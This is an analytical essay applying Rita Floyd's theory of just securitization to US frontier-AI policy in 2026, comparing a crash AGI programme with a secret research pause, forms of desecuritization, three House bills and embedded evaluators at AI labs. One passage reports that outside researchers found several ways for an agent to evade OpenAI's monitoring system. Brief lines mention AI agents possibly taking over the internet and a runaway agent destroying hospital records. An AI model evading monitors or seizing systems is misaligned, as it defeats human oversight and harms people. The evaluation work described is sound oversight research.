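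Congress could provide a more realistic test. Fidler and Kristoffersen describe two competing House bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, because its sponsors do not want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus". If the FRONTIER Act passed and reviews of similarly capable models became more open, capability alone could not explain the present secrecy. The result would still depend partly on how Congress wrote the rules, since the Commerce Department, though a civilian body, issued the export directive against Anthropic.

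## When exceptional treatment is justified and how it can be ended

An explanation of why officials turned to secrecy and discretionary powers in 2026 would not settle whether they were right to do so. An official's motives do not determine whether an exception is necessary, and even a sincere official can make a terrible mistake. Securitization theory does not address whether such measures are justified, because its founders declined to judge whether threats are real. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, has tried to fill this gap with a theory of "just securitization".

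### Floyd's criteria

Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) borrows from the just war tradition, which sets conditions for starting, fighting and ending wars. She argues that securitization resembles war because both involve extraordinary measures and politicians misuse both for other ends. Her theory covers measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm they risk. This standard is stricter than her test for when a securitization has succeeded.

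In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd lists five criteria for starting a securitization and three for carrying it out:

1. Just reason: there is an objective existential threat, meaning a danger that is probable enough and that threatens the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals.
2. Just referent: the thing protected deserves protection. Human beings always do. A state does if it satisfies its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
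3. Right intention: the securitizing actor sincerely wants to protect what it claims to be protecting.
4. Proportionality: the expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only protection from the threat counts as good.
5. Chance of success: securitization is more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.
6. Proportionate measures: the measures suit the threat and aim only at it.
7. Necessity: the measures work, cause as little harm as possible, and do less harm to the thing protected than giving up the securitization would.
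8. Discrimination: the people carrying out the measures respect certain human rights.

An actor that satisfies the first five criteria may securitize but does not have to. Floyd deliberately makes the criteria strict, and she allows that no real case may ever have met them.

### A crash programme and a secret pause

The criteria lead to different conclusions about two kinds of AI policy. One is a crash AGI programme like those proposed in 2024, with secret research, long contracts and priority access to supplies. The other is a temporary secret pause, in which a government might order AI labs to stop work for six months on mathematics that could break widely used encryption, and forbid them to mention the order. The NSA made a milder request of this kind in 2026. A request that companies freely agree to may not be a securitization in Floyd's sense, so the compulsory version is the better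 test of the criteria.

| Criterion | Crash AGI programme | Secret six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Needs three forecasts: AGI is near, a rival is building it, and the winner gains lasting power over the loser | Passes if the method is close to working and would disable systems people depend on |
| Just referent | Doubtful if the programme exposes people abroad to a system nobody can control | Passes, since people everywhere rely on encryption |
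| Right intention | Fails if the real aim is supremacy | Fails if an intelligence agency wants the weakness for itself |
| Proportionality | Depends on the chances of sabotage, war and loss of control | Depends on what defenders lose by learning less |
| Chance of success | Weak while governments have hardly tried the alternatives | Good if foreign labs are years behind |
| Proportionate measures | Fails if priority orders cover the whole "AI ecosystem" | Passes if the order names one line of research |
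| Necessity | Hard to show, because a race may create the danger it is meant to prevent | Passes only while someone is replacing the vulnerable systems |
| Discrimination | Depends on whether researchers may object and resign | Depends on how long researchers must stay silent, and about what |

The first criterion separates the two proposals most clearly. If the three forecasts behind the crash programme are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Floyd requires a "sufficiently high" probability without giving a number, so one in eight might be enough if national survival were at stake. But the 2024 commissioners published no evidence for the first two forecasts. The claim behind the pause is much easier to check, because a few cryptographers with clearances could try the new method on a deliberately weakened version of the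 encryption and see how quickly it breaks.

The fourth criterion is harder for a crash programme to meet than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Floyd would count all of the expected harms against the exception, but would not count the new medicines and economic growth that supporters of AGI often point to, because the programme's stated purpose is defence.

The value of the pause depends mainly on how soon other countries would make the same discovery. Suppose American labs are six months from a working attack, which spies would then steal, and banks and hospitals need 24 months to replace their systems. If foreign labs working alone need 36 months, a pause can protect everyone, but only if the government renews it twice to cover the full 24 months. If foreign labs need only eight months, the pause gains two months at most. Officials who order a temporary pause should therefore say at the start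 that it may be useless unless they extend it.

An agency's intentions are difficult to prove, but how soon it starts replacing the weak systems gives some evidence of them. An agency that wants to protect the public will start as soon as the pause begins, while one that wants to keep the weakness for spying has a reason to wait.

On the public evidence, the crash programme fails the first step of the test for exceptional treatment. The secret pause could pass the test if experts confirmed the danger and the government used the time to repair the systems.

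### When securitizing becomes a duty

Floyd (2024) argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that permissible securitization becomes obligatory only after someone has tried feasible, less harmful options at least once and those options have failed. This "last resort" condition replaces the chance-of-success criterion. It also means that a duty to securitize depends on an earlier duty to politicize, which for Floyd includes both debating the issue and putting ordinary measures in place.

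Floyd argues that a government need not be required to securitize even when that already seems the best option, because a prediction is weaker evidence than a failed attempt and there is some moral value in leaving actors a choice until the evidence is strong. Trying ordinary measures first may also reduce the number of threats that need securitization, which helps if a government judges it the best response to ten threats but has the resources for only five. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that people must carry out certain rescues even when the rescue harms someone, unless it would demand a very serious personal sacrifice. Floyd replies that Frowe's example, a runaway trolley that a bystander can divert, has no milder alternative to try.

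Floyd makes an exception when an actor already knows that the alternatives cannot work. For example, a government under ballistic missile attack does not have to try diplomacy before firing its interceptors.

By this standard nobody has a duty to launch a crash AGI programme, because governments have barely tried milder options, such as binding security standards for AI labs or sustained negotiations with China. The pause is closer to the missile case, because a lab cannot take back a code-breaking method once it has published it. But a government can ask for a voluntary pause before ordering one, so it would have a duty to compel one only if a company refused or broke its word.

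In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd (2024) adds that states have an overriding duty to protect people within their own territory. This duty applies only when the securitization is otherwise justified, so it does not by itself support the national framing of AI. A state that protected its citizens by putting everyone else at risk would have trouble showing that it respects the needs of outsiders.

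### Speed and the preference for ordinary politics

The criminologist Ian Loader, who commented on the theory in the symposium Floyd introduced, doubts that officials will ever use the criteria. Weighing evidence and comparing possible futures takes time, and a securitizing actor demands immediate action. Officials also tend to deny that they are securitizing anything, so they can refuse the test. The White House, for instance, describes its review of AI models as voluntary. Rataj, in a thesis at Central European University, objects that the theory underrates the uncertainty of any judgment about a rival's capabilities and intentions. This uncertainty is a far worse problem for the crash programme than for the pause.

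Wæver preferred ordinary politics from the start, since the security label lets the people in office decide the extent of their own powers. Floyd shares some of this worry and quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compares security to a fire engine that risks running people down on its way to a fire. But Floyd thinks some exceptions are right, and that citizens need a standard for telling which. An official can also use such a standard as a checklist to present a bad decision as a careful one, especially when the evidence is secret.

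The best defence of exceptions is that some threats develop faster than legislatures can act. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, warned that AI was advancing far more rapidly than people first assumed. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organization Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Both were arguing for legislation, though. Senator Schiff wanted Congress to act, and Freedman supported a bill that relies on independent verifiers because fixed rules would soon be out of date.

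Congress can draft a bill quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks from the first draft of one AI bill in 2026 to its introduction in the House. Passing a bill takes much longer, and that one was still not law in December. But a legislature does not have to vote on each emergency. It can authorize an official in advance to act within hours, name the dangers that justify acting, and require a hearing afterwards. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for a standing emergency power, but not for keeping the criteria for its use secret or leaving the decision unreviewed once the immediate danger is over.

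This also answers much of Loader's objection. Officials may have no time for Floyd's criteria during a crisis, but legislators can apply them when they write the law, and courts can apply that law afterwards.

### How an exception ends

Floyd argues that actors have a duty to end a securitization, either immediately if it was unjust or once the threat is gone if it was just. The actor should ideally announce the end publicly and stop both the security language and the measures. It should then repair the damage so that the same conflict does not start again. A pause on research can meet these conditions on a known date. It is hard to say when a crash programme would end, because a country that has won a race still has a lead to defend.

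Lene Hansen, a Danish scholar of international relations, distinguished four forms of desecuritization in *Reconstructing Desecuritisation* (2012). These are changes in how people treat an issue, so they correspond only loosely to legal reforms, but they help show which reforms would return AI to ordinary politics.

In change through stabilization, rivals remain rivals but gradually stop treating every dispute as a matter of survival, as in the détente of the 1970s. Expiry dates can work similarly, because officials keep an exceptional power but must regularly ask for it again. This is why the lapse of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information gave Congress some leverage over the administration. But expiry dates often fail. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congressional oversight is another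 partial step. Members and cleared staff could read the NSA's classified tests and look for mistakes, but could not tell voters what they found.

Rearticulation goes further by offering a political solution to the problem behind the security claim. Legislation does this most directly, since it turns "stop this dangerous model" into a rule that people can debate and amend. Published criteria would answer Conner's questions about which models the unpublished US framework covers. Judicial review lets a company make the government defend its reasons, as Anthropic did over its designation as a supply chain risk. Independent evaluation also counts if the evaluators can publish their findings, because outsiders then have evidence to argue from.

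Hansen's other two forms are less welcome for AI. In replacement, one issue stops being a security matter while another becomes one. Officials could stop talking about a race with China, start talking about hackers, and keep the same powers. A law that ties each power to a named danger would make this harder. In silencing, the issue drops out of public discussion. That may calm a quarrel between ethnic groups, but with AI the measures could continue unseen. Floyd's requirement of a public announcement rules out silencing.

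### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, December 3), and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

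All three would improve on an unpublished framework in one respect, because an act of Congress is public and agencies normally have to publish binding rules. Some entries in this comparison follow from general administrative law and not from the bills themselves:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Emergency orders, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block a release |
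| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the public would see | Developers' safety frameworks and reports on new models | Probably the licensing rules | Probably the safety standards |
| Who could contest a decision | The developer, at a hearing and then in court (July version) | Probably a developer refused approval, in court | The developer, and injured third parties by suing |
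| What would probably stay secret | Companies' confidential test data | Much of the evidence behind an approval | Evaluators' detailed findings |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the most precise safeguards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that a developer under an emergency order could ask for a fast hearing, at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order, plus a report twice a year on how the secretary was using the power. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The orders could even cover models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, which, as its title indicates, also faults the bill for doing little to set up the office that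 would carry it out.

Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the same section. If the revised bill keeps this clause, an official who feared such a catastrophe could not restrict a company's models with an export-control letter, the way the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's in June. The official could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy, and a court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

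The MONITOR Act would give the government more control over AI companies by requiring approval before they release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That would be a considerable change, because a company can appeal a formal refusal but may have nothing to show a judge after a discouraging phone call. Desecuritizing AI is therefore compatible with stricter regulation.

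Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act draft to be the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" but do not describe the hearings or appeals.

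The SAFE draft has a serious timing problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government might have an emergency power without the published standards that are supposed to guide it. The sponsors could avoid this by bringing the rules on hearings and appeals into force on the same day as the power.

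The people who would bear the risk have no obvious way to contest an approval, although a developer can contest a refusal. The SAFE draft would help them after harm occurs by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Someone whose hospital lost its records to a runaway AI agent could sue, and the trial might reveal what the company had known. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a developer's blueprint from June, notes that such liability needs a workable legal standard before it has much force.

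The institute also observes that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that testers can keep up. Because there are about five frontier labs, it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. CAISI would need a far larger budget to do that well. None of these bills would necessarily make the NSA's classified tests public, since a regulator in the Commerce Department can't simply declassify another agency's secrets.

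### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies gave outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to act. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators keep inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

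OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

Access like this can produce information that the public would otherwise never get. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the test began. Few legislators could have found that gap by asking questions at a hearing.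 OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

But these companies can end their agreements or choose a friendlier evaluator next time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. No outsider has a legal right to contest a redaction, and readers can judge only what is published, without knowing how important the missing lines are. In September, a coalition letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

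The White House has started to push in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This was much faster than legislation, but a task force can drop a deadline as easily as it set one. Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a developer that hires and pays them. The public still cannot learn from any of these arrangements how the government itself decides which models to hold back.

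### Managing AI as an ordinary risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage the risks of AI through conventional policymaking, "without routinely resorting to securitization". They expect this to produce more lasting and cooperative policies than looking for threats would. This is plausible, because governments can justify a safety margin or a reporting duty without naming an enemy, so a rival can adopt the same rule without admitting defeat. The word "routinely" also leaves room for exceptions in an occasional emergency. But their evidence is about how texts describe AI, not about the results of any policy, so it makes the recommendation more attractive without testing it.

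Critics can object that risk management will be too slow. If Dario Amodei was right when he said in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, the danger could arrive before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, even if Congress passed it immediately.

Ordinary politics may also be too weak, because it allows trade-offs and a well-funded industry is good at getting the ones it likes. Governments have handled climate change by ordinary means for decades while global emissions kept rising. The ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed a treaty against the chemicals responsible in 1987. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, while the most capable AI models have no obvious substitute.

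The ARI letter suggests that ordinary politics can produce strict rules. Its signatories call the risks of advanced AI "plausibly existential", as grave a claim as any securitizing actor makes, but they ask the Senate for binding standards, audits and freedom for the states to go further. Congress could add a fast emergency power with a hearing and an expiry date, so that officials would not have to improvise one from export law. That would answer most of the objection that ordinary politics is too slow. It would answer the objection that ordinary politics is too weak only if a regulator were willing to use the power against a profitable model from a popular company, which no statute can guarantee.
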